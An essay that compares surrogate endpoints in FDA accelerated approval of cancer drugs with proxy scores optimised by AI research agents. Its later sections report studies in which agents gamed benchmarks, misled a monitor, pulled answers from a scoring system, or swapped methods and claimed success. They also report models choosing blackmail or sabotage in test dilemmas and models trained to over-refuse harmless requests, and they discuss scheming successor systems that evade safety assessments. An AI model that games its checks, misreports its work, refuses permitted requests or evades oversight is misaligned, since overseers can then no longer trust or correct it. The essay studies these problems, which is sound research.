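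The confirmatory trial of a more effective drug tends to finish sooner, so fewer patients receive the drug during the provisional period. Among the breast cancer indications, this period averaged 16 months where the drug improved survival and 36 months where it did not. As a result, most patients who got early access to a breast cancer drug got one that did not lengthen life.

### Confirming one surrogate with another

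Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues studied, 21 relied on progression-free survival and seven on response rate, sometimes together with how long responses lasted. The FDA granted another of these despite a negative confirmatory trial. A drug can therefore enter the market because it shrinks tumors and receive regular approval because it delays their growth, without anyone learning whether it lengthens life.

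FDA officials answer that survival trials are often impractical, which is true when patients live for many years or switch to the new drug. But if survival evidence is missing at conversion to regular approval, later follow-up seldom provides it. Tibau and colleagues found that of 52 confirmatory trials that had relied on surrogates at conversion, only seven had shown a survival gain after a median of five more years. Four of the 77 trials showed improvements in quality of life after conversion.

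The patients in the confirmatory trial may also differ from those for whom the FDA first approved the drug. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval was for a different indication, often an earlier stage of treatment. Newly diagnosed patients are easier to recruit if they cannot yet get the drug outside the trial. But a benefit for them does not show that the drug helps people who have exhausted several other treatments, so the FDA has to assume that the result applies to those people too.

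Even a clearly negative result may not lead to prompt action. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* describes a study by Catherine Hwang and colleagues of four withdrawn cancer indications. The first negative results appeared 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months.

### Regular approval without the duty to confirm

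A company can avoid a confirmatory trial if the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate from the start. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study of 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers, excluding blood cancers, between 2006 and 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated approvals. In recent years, most approvals that relied on surrogates were regular ones.

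| Share of approvals | 2006 to 2010 | 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure was overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Main measure was progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main measure was response rate | 10% | 42.6% |
| Trial had no control group | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Brian Shkabari and colleagues, who ran the study, argue that this removes a safety net. Some of these approvals may be justified. If a drug is already known to lengthen life in one group of patients, the FDA might reasonably ask for less evidence in a similar group, and 60% of the approvals were for new uses of existing drugs. But response rate predicts survival poorly in many cancers, and these companies don't have to find out whether it predicted survival for their drug. The 2022 reform could make things worse if companies respond to the stricter rules by seeking regular approval on the same evidence. The study doesn't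 show whether that has happened.

### Survival as a check for harm

The FDA has responded to cases like venetoclax, which delayed progression in myeloma while more patients died, by asking companies to watch survival more closely. Its August 2025 draft guidance, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials*, recommends overall survival as the main measure when feasible. It considers survival most suitable for cancers that kill quickly, such as metastatic pancreatic cancer, for patients who have already had several treatments, and for diseases where other drugs are known to lengthen life.

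When a randomized trial uses a main measure other than survival, the company should still plan in advance how to check whether the drug increases deaths. Large trials should include interim checks early enough to limit the number of patients exposed to a harmful drug. The guidance also recommends following patients after they stop treatment and generally limiting planned switches from the control group to the new drug. It warns that groups of unequal size, like those in the venetoclax trial, can make survival comparisons less precise.

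In a comment reproduced in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, Bishal Gyawali, a cancer researcher at Queen's University in Canada, questioned the emphasis on safety. Checking for harm means making sure survival is no worse, but patients hope it will be better. Suppose a trial estimates that the death rate with a new drug is 0.95 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.13. This makes a 20% increase in the death rate unlikely, but the drug may still have no benefit.

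The recommendations also apply only to randomized trials, and most accelerated approvals have been based on trials with no control group. The FDA prefers randomized trials for accelerated approval of cancer drugs but accepts others in some circumstances. In April 2026 the survival guidance was still a draft, and even final guidance would not bind companies.

### ICER's proposals

In their April 2026 report, Kaltenboeck and colleagues propose that the FDA publicly state, before the results of a confirmatory trial are known, how much benefit it expects from a given change in the surrogate, and by when. If the trial failed, the agency would publish an "after action report" explaining why. Confidentiality rules now limit what the FDA can disclose, so when it withdraws a drug, other companies may not learn whether the drug, the trial or the surrogate was at fault. The proposal would turn the transfer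 hypothesis behind each approval into a prediction that outsiders could check.

They also want outside advisers to review every accelerated approval, once the FDA has reformed its advisory committees. The agency would rate how uncertain each drug's benefit is, and doctors would obtain informed consent from patients who take these drugs. Insurers would cover the drugs only at or below a price that reflects their expected benefit. If a company could not justify missing its trial deadline, the FDA might have to begin withdrawing the drug.

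Some of these ideas could backfire. Insurers might use uncertainty ratings as an excuse to deny coverage, and small companies often depend on early sales to pay for their confirmatory trials. The proposals draw on a literature review, 15 interviews and a meeting of insurers, drug companies and patient advocates, but most are untested. Most also would not apply to a drug with regular approval, even one shown only to shrink tumors.

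### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Starting the confirmatory trial before approval has the most direct support. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 cancer indications that the FDA converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at the time of approval and 5.6 years if it was not. The corresponding times to withdrawal were 3.8 and 7.3 years in the study of withdrawals by Tibau and colleagues.

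Companies with more money or better drugs may start their trials earlier and finish them sooner, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. It probably explains some of it, given what happened with pralatrexate. Starting early did not clearly change the odds that a drug would eventually be withdrawn, but there is little reason to expect that it would, since it only means the answer arrives sooner.

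The evidence conflicts on whether confirmation is generally getting faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years in 1992 to 2013 to 2.3 years in 2014 to 2024. Liu and colleagues found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years among approvals from 2013 to 2017. If the first analysis grouped drugs by year of approval, it would understate recent conversion times, because a drug approved in 2022 would be in the average only if it had converted by 2024, and slower conversions would be missing.

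Some evidence also supports demanding a larger benefit at the outset. Tibau and colleagues scored the early trials on a European scale that combines a drug's effect on the disease with its side effects and patients' quality of life. Among indications with a final decision, the FDA withdrew 28% of the low-scoring ones, compared with 11% of the others. However, 62 of the 86 low-scoring indications received regular approval, so a strict cut-off would have kept out many drugs that the FDA later accepted, including any that lengthened life.

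Doctors can treat a slow confirmation as a warning that a drug may not improve survival. In the study of conversions, drugs that improved survival reached regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. The warning is imperfect because trials in slow-growing cancers take longer even when the drug works.

The case for faster withdrawal powers is weaker than it looks. The FDA has used the new procedure in only one contested case, Pepaxto, and it had begun asking companies to withdraw failed drugs before the law changed. Most companies agreed without disputing the request.

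Limiting the provisional period would probably save money. Naci and colleagues estimated that if early access had lasted no more than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, Medicare would have paid about $179,000 per year of life gained instead of $263,000.

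## What AI research agents do with a measurable goal

A drug company may wait a year or more to learn whether a new drug improves a surrogate. An AI research agent can test more than a hundred ideas against a proxy in two days, so it has many more chances to find ideas that improve only the proxy. Most of these agents work in a loop. The agent turns the goal into a plan, proposes candidates, gets a score for each one and uses the scores to decide what to try next. The loop needs a score, so a person or the agent first has to decide how to measure the goal.

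### Co-Scientist's tournament of ideas

Google built Co-Scientist on its Gemini models and first described it in 2025. A scientist gives the system a goal in ordinary language. The system first turns this goal into a draft list of preferences, constraints and criteria, such as whether the ideas must be new and whether a laboratory could test them. The scientist can then change the list (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

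Several agents then divide the work. One searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another criticizes them like a peer reviewer, and a third ranks them. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points under the Elo rating system used in chess. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and updates their ratings. Another agent combines or rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the competition, which *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research, calls an "idea tournament".

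Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as Co-Scientist used more computing time. But these ratings only show how the model ranked ideas against each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that self-critique and search do not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim. Human experts favored Co-Scientist only slightly. For 11 biomedical goals, they ranked its answers and those of three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

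The tournament works roughly like an expert panel that decides which compounds deserve a trial. However, panel members bring different training and experience, while in Co-Scientist the same underlying model proposes the ideas, criticizes them and picks the winners.

### Leukemia cells in a dish

Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for new uses for approved drugs, starting with 2,300 drugs and 34 types of cancer. Cancer doctors reviewed 30 of the system's top suggestions and chose five drugs to test on laboratory-grown cells of acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Three of the drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited the cells.

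The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukemia, even in a laboratory. Experts chose three from the system's list, and only one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration of KIRA6 each type of cell required, in nanomolar (nM). A lower number means the drug is more potent.

| Cells | Concentration for half of the maximum effect |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 nM |
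| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a cells as against the non-leukemia cells. But two of the four leukemia lines were less sensitive than the non-leukemia cells, so KIRA6 would probably harm other cells before the dose was high enough to treat those two lines. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best against leukemias of primitive, stem-like cells. They may be right, but one very sensitive cell line out of four is weak evidence for this.

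These experiments measured effects on cells in a dish, which are even further from survival than tumor shrinkage is. Researchers would still have to find a dose that patients can tolerate, check that enough of the drug reaches the bone marrow, and run trials to see whether leukemia retreats and patients live longer. Gottweis and colleagues say that strong laboratory results do not guarantee clinical success and describe their experiments as a viability check.

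Two of the successful drugs show that inhibiting leukemia cells in the lab doesn't guarantee that a drug will be effective or safe in patients. Binimetinib inhibited most of the leukemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nM, but in an earlier trial it had done little for patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it as part of a first treatment instead, which might work better but remains untested. The other drug, cerivastatin, is a cholesterol drug that Bayer withdrew in 2001 after patients died of severe muscle breakdown, a side effect that tests on leukemia cells cannot detect.

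Four of the eight drugs tested alone had an effect, but the test had no comparison group of drugs that doctors had chosen without Co-Scientist, so it is hard to tell how much Co-Scientist contributed to this result. Trials that measure tumor shrinkage can often do without a control group, but this test needed one because many drugs can inhibit cancer cells in a dish.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

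Agents can run the whole loop without a laboratory if the research is about AI itself. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has benchmarks (standard tests with automatic scoring) for many kinds of bad behavior. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten of these behaviors in small language models. The failures included deception (giving false information under pressure despite having the correct information), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

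Chen and colleagues chose failures that people could already measure, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the McNamara fallacy, the habit of attending only to what is easy to count, as a general danger in how AI scientists choose problems.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method in writing before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the score before their next attempts. The rules banned training on benchmark questions and copying answers from a stronger model.

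The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}.$$

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterward, the method closed half of the headroom, which is the gap between the original score and 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark. For example, a method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores zero, although its ordinary average is 50%.

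Chen and colleagues also checked the best methods in ways that the agents could not optimize directly.

| Measure | What the agents saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | Their scores | Improved for all ten failures |
| A held-out benchmark | Nothing | Better than the untrained model for all ten |
| Audits, in which an AI model invents conversations and rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10 | Nothing | Better for almost every failure and conversation length |
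| Held-out benchmark on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Nothing | The gains held up |
| General knowledge, math and following instructions | Pass or fail | All passed, but instruction-following fell for all ten |

The audits are the strongest evidence, because the researchers had already used the held-out benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit. They loosely resemble a drug's confirmatory trial, but an AI model both sets up and judges the audits, while researchers running a confirmatory trial can count deaths.

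In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, their best solution reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. But these agents were optimizing for the audit itself, so it was no longer a held-out measure.

### The comparison with human researchers

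The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting new teams of agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer out of roughly 150, and picking the highest score favors methods that got lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. A cancer trial would have a similar bias if it compared the best of 150 drugs with one untested prescription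 from each of 30 doctors.

The result still suggests that agents can find useful methods cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

### One benchmark or several

The gains did not carry over when agents optimized a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark the team was optimizing. It closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, meaning the model had become worse on that one.

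Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods had almost no effect, on average, on the other measures. The agents also found that a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing more requests of all kinds. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95% of the headroom, compared with 43% for methods that did not. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

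Response rate has the same limitation, since it does not measure side effects. The comparison is imperfect because a drug's side effects may be unrelated to how it shrinks tumors, whereas refusing requests raises the jailbreak score. The agents' easiest way to improve that score therefore also made the model less useful.

Even a score that combines several benchmarks may become less informative near the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two failures. Lower audit scores indicate safer methods.

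| Position in the benchmark ranking | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking did much better in the audits than those at the bottom, but those at the top did little or no better than those in the middle. Comparing the ranking with the audits is like comparing surrogates with survival across many cancer trials, with training methods in place of trials. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether audit results stop improving toward the top of the ranking or only improve more slowly. The audits are also another proxy, so even a close match with the ranking would not show a real benefit in the way survival data can for a drug.

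### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would help the model achieve its goal. To reduce this behavior, the researchers trained a model directly on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of bad behavior on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

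Separate audits using other situations did not show a matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Similarly, if a cancer drug clears tumors from the liver but cannot reach the brain, doctors who scan only the liver will miss any tumors there are in the brain. Doctors can scan the brain too, but nobody has a complete list of the situations in which an AI model might misbehave.

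The researchers also trained a model on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These examples looked much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement on it with about 1/28 of the training data. The model trained on them did best overall in the audits.

Optimizing for a test therefore doesn't always make it useless. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues never saw the benchmark questions, and they had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. Both rules may help explain why their gains carried over, though the two studies also used different models and tests.

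### A loss the check could not detect

Before accepting a method, Chen and colleagues checked whether it had damaged the model's general abilities. One check used 200 prompts with instructions that a program could verify. Scores fell for the best method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them. Every method still passed because, with so few prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that the model's abilities are unchanged.

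Each drop could be due to chance, but it would be surprising if all ten were. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the ten results were independent, the chance of ten decreases would be 1 in 1,024. The results were not fully independent, because some failures shared a starting model and all used the same prompts. Still, training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

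The FDA worried about PI3K inhibitors for a similar reason, since survival looked worse in several trials. Extra deaths are far more serious than ignored instructions, but AI researchers can run a larger test in hours, while a larger clinical trial takes years. With ten times as many prompts, they could detect a drop of about 4 points.

### Methods that worked on one kind of data

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that may become important if people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, which makes more mistakes. The score was the performance gap recovered:

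$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result of the method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could not see the answers in the test data used to measure the 0.97, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, so the figure is probably too high.

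The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on math and computer code. The method with the highest score worked on both. The other worked on math but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers also tried another leading method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's existing knowledge.

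Vemurafenib likewise worked much better in melanoma than in colorectal cancer, but researchers learned why and then found a drug combination that worked better. Wen and colleagues have plausible explanations for the failures on code and on the larger model, but have not yet tested a fix for either.

### Errors and cheating

An agent can also report a misleading result because it did not run the experiment it planned. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked AI agents to turn four machine learning ideas into research papers with little human help. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by an experimental conference for research with AI first authors, which took 48 of 254 valid submissions.

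In one failed attempt, the agent was supposed to combine two complex methods. The training run hit a time limit after completing 1% of its steps, and the agent decided to rewrite the program with a simpler, more familiar method. In other cases, agents ignored instructions to use current software, forgot earlier decisions or declared success despite obvious failures. These agents used models from 2025, so agents using newer models may make fewer mistakes like these.

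Chen and colleagues guarded against such substitutions by using another AI model as a monitor. It compared each method's code with its written description and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

COMET, the trial of monitoring for early breast lesions, also departed from its plan, because many women did not follow their assignment. But the women made that decision themselves and the investigators recorded what happened, whereas readers of an agent's report may never find out that it swapped one method for another.

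Some agents broke the rules to get a better score. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was among the study's reported best methods.

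A doctor who measured a tumor several times and recorded only the smallest result would get the same kind of false improvement. Central review can prevent this in a drug trial. The doctor may be biased without realizing it, but some of the agents explicitly planned to exploit random error.

The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, since the monitor could miss cases. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The agents in the weak-to-strong study found several ways to avoid doing the task as intended, including extracting some of the correct answers from the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

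### Why more optimization can widen the gap

An agent can also do harm without cheating if its score leaves out something that matters, as in Russell's cancer story. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must happen. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the agent's score includes only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the agent can improve one attribute only by reducing another.

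For example, suppose a team has ten months to improve a cancer drug. It spends $x$ months on shrinking tumors and $y$ months on reducing side effects, so $x + y = 10$. The first months on each problem help the most, so the value to patients is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. An agent that manages the team's time is scored only on tumor shrinkage, $\sqrt{x}$. It starts with a plan that puts one month into shrinkage, then keeps moving time from side effects to shrinkage because that raises its score.

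| Months on shrinkage | Months on side effects | Agent's score | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the agent's changes help patients, because the original plan neglected shrinkage. After the halfway point, its score keeps rising while the value to patients falls, and the final plan is worse than the original. Someone who checked only the first few changes would conclude that the score was a good guide.

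Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its score. This is not always harmful. If the value to patients were $x + y$, it would be 10 in every row of the table.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. Let $s$ be a state of the world, $U(s)$ its value to the person, and $C(s) \le 0$ the requirement that it be possible with the available resources. The condition is that

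$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every value $u$. Roughly, this means that no amount of improvement in one attribute can make up for unlimited losses in another. If the condition holds, then however low a value $u$ someone names, the agent will eventually push the person's value down to $u$ or below, as long as the attributes missing from the score can fall far enough. In the example, the value never drops below 3.16 because the team cannot spend less than zero months on side effects. A patient's health can fall much further.

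The theorem assumes that the agent continues until it reaches the highest possible score and that nobody changes what the score measures before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who updates the score over time can end up better off. In the example, a manager could add side effects to the score once the team was dividing its time equally.

In the venetoclax trial in myeloma, a measure similarly failed to track what it stood for: progression-free survival improved, but more patients died. The trial shows what a score can leave out, but it doesn't show the effects of repeated optimization, because the investigators had not adjusted the drug hundreds of times to improve that measure.

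In a week-long experiment by Chen and colleagues, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring solution, at 48, made the model refuse too many harmless requests and failed a separate check. The best solution that passed scored only 22. The score did not include helpfulness, so the agents could raise the score by making the model less helpful, as one would expect from the theorem.

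But the agents were far from the limit the theorem describes. About a third of their solutions (116 of 340) reduced all ten kinds of harm, so reducing one kind did not yet require increasing another.

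## When the real outcome is slow or impossible to observe

The agents in the alignment experiments could score a new method after about half an hour of training. A drug company may wait years to learn whether a drug lengthens life. Developers may have no safe way to learn whether a much more capable AI system will behave well, because the direct test is to deploy it. The comparison with cancer research is weakest here, since doctors can eventually count deaths and discover that a surrogate measure did not predict survival.

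### Fast, slow and unsafe feedback

| Work | Early check | Real outcome | When people learn the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code and formal proofs | Automatic tests, proof-checking software | The program works, the theorem is true | Seconds to days |
| A new cancer drug | Tumor shrinkage, delayed progression | Patients live longer or better | Years |
| A much more capable AI system | Behavior in tests, signals inside the model | It behaves well when it could do serious harm | Possibly only after the harm |

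When feedback is fast, an agent's mistakes usually do little harm because it can discard them before anyone relies on them. Fast checks can still miss mistakes. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and a program can pass all its tests but crash on an input nobody thought to test. But people usually notice these mistakes soon after they start using the result, and can fix them.

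When feedback is slow, patients take the drug before its effect on survival is known, and someone has to keep counting deaths. Cancer researchers have not always done so. The effect on survival was unknown for more than a third of the accelerated approvals that Naci and colleagues examined, even though a trial could have measured it.

Whether it is safe to rely on feedback depends on what the AI system can do. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, its developer can correct the next version. If a system could evade monitoring and copy itself to other computers, its developer might not get a chance to correct it.

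### Javorsky's argument about cancer

*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that data, biology and incentives limit cancer research more than a shortage of intelligence does, contrary to what AI companies assume when they promise a cure. AI does best where the rules are complete or the data are plentiful, and she thinks biology has neither.

Her main example is AlphaFold, which people often cite as proof of what AI can do for medicine. In an April 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said it succeeded because scientists around the world had spent decades adding protein sequences and structures to a shared database. Cancer researchers have no comparable database. The United States does not even have a national collection of cancer genetics and scans that research groups can share. Laboratory animals are a poor substitute for patient data, since by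 her account more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people.

AI could multiply the number of drugs waiting for a trial, but it can't supply more patients to join trials or make the disease progress faster. COVID-19 vaccine trials could finish quickly because people who catch the virus usually have symptoms within 7 to 10 days. Researchers had also already worked on the underlying technology for over a decade. By contrast, Javorsky says most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years.

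A good drug may also fail for financial reasons. Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company may not earn enough to justify the cost of seeking approval. Javorsky says promising antibiotics, including some that AI helped discover, have been abandoned for this reason.

Javorsky argues that intelligence is not the scarce resource. She points out that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, but cancer mortality and the number of new drugs did not improve to match. Von Eschenbach had used the growing number of cancer papers to argue that the country could end cancer deaths by 2015. Javorsky draws the opposite conclusion from similar growth, and the record so far supports her.

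But she understates the progress. The US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991. The FDA's main drug center approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 49 a year from 2020 to 2024, although she describes approvals as flat for decades. The growth of the literature is also weak evidence about intelligence, because a thousand more routine papers may add less than one scientist who sees what the existing papers have missed.

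Javorsky also compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is about 1.3% of that amount, but this does not show that the investors would otherwise have paid for cancer research.

She wants more money for specialized AI tools, such as software that predicts whether a drug will be toxic, and for projects like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. She also hopes AI will find substances in the blood that show early whether a treatment is working. These would be new surrogates, which researchers would have to test against survival like the old ones.

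### Amodei's case for faster progress

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Javorsky was partly answering, makes the strongest case on the other side. Amodei accepts most of the obstacles she lists, and even gives a cancer cure as an example of a project that may have a minimum duration, however intelligent the researchers are. But he expects AI to do much more than analyze existing data. Like a biologist, it would design experiments, direct laboratories and invent ways to measure things, so it could help produce the data that Javorsky says is missing.

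Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as gene sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

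CRISPR is a good example of a missed opportunity, but the opportunity looks more obvious now than it did then. A list of successes also leaves out the clever ideas that failed because the biology turned out to be different from what researchers expected, so readers of such a list will probably overestimate how much intelligence alone can achieve.

Amodei argues more convincingly that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the usual sample-size formula supports this. In the earlier invented example of a cancer with a median survival of 12 months, a trial needed about 630 deaths to detect a drug that extended median survival to 15 months. If a drug extended it to 36 months, about 26 deaths would be enough. A trial that enrolled 60 patients at 20 a month would then produce a result in about a year and a half, compared with four and a half years for the weaker drug.

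A trial that small would miss many harms. If a side effect strikes 5% of patients, there is about a one in five chance that none of the 30 who took the drug would have it. The calculation also works only for cancers that kill quickly. Amodei is especially hopeful about drugs that would stop cancer at its beginning, but a trial of such a drug has to wait until enough people in the comparison group develop cancer, however well the drug works.

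Amodei thinks reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases are possible, and he puts the recent fall in the death rate at about 2% a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. A 95% fall would take about 150 years, or about 230 at the average annual fall of 1.3% since 1991. His forecast therefore goes further than his own argument, because AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the current pace. He says his list of predictions has no rigorous method behind it.

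Javorsky and Amodei mostly disagree about facts, and human trials can settle much of the disagreement. If drugs that AI systems design or select succeed in trials much more often than other drugs, or help patients much more, then better thinking was a large part of what was missing. If AI only supplies more candidates and the same share of them fail, Javorsky is right about the bottleneck. A fair comparison must include every candidate that entered trials, since companies are more likely to publicize the successes.

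### How an AI safety assessment could mislead

No trial of this kind can show in advance whether a much more capable AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which AI agents help with the research needed to judge their successors. People and agents gather evidence about the next agent and estimate the probability that it is "scheming", meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the risk looks low enough, they deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess the one after it.

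Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the first agent is not scheming and nobody sabotages the research.

The argument starts with "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but in others people's judgment is systematically poor. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They eventually corrected the mistake because they could keep doing experiments, and being wrong in the meantime was not dangerous.

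Alignment researchers face this kind of fuzzy task whenever they interpret a result. They cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they rely on proxies. They test whether the model is honest, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or experiment on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge what the results imply about the system they want to deploy. Cancer researchers can use data from many trials to check whether tumor shrinkage predicts survival, but alignment researchers have no equivalent of the survival data.

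Training could also leave agents making mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose agents write 100 flawed papers, 80 with obvious flaws and 20 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones. Developers then train the agents to write papers that reviewers approve.

| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
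| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 10 | 20 | 11 | 19 |

The reviewers now find 85% fewer flaws, but the number of flaws they miss has fallen by only 27%, so they may overestimate how much more reliable the research has become. Training still makes the research somewhat better in this example, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that it could also increase the number of subtle flaws, since it rewards any error that looks convincing.

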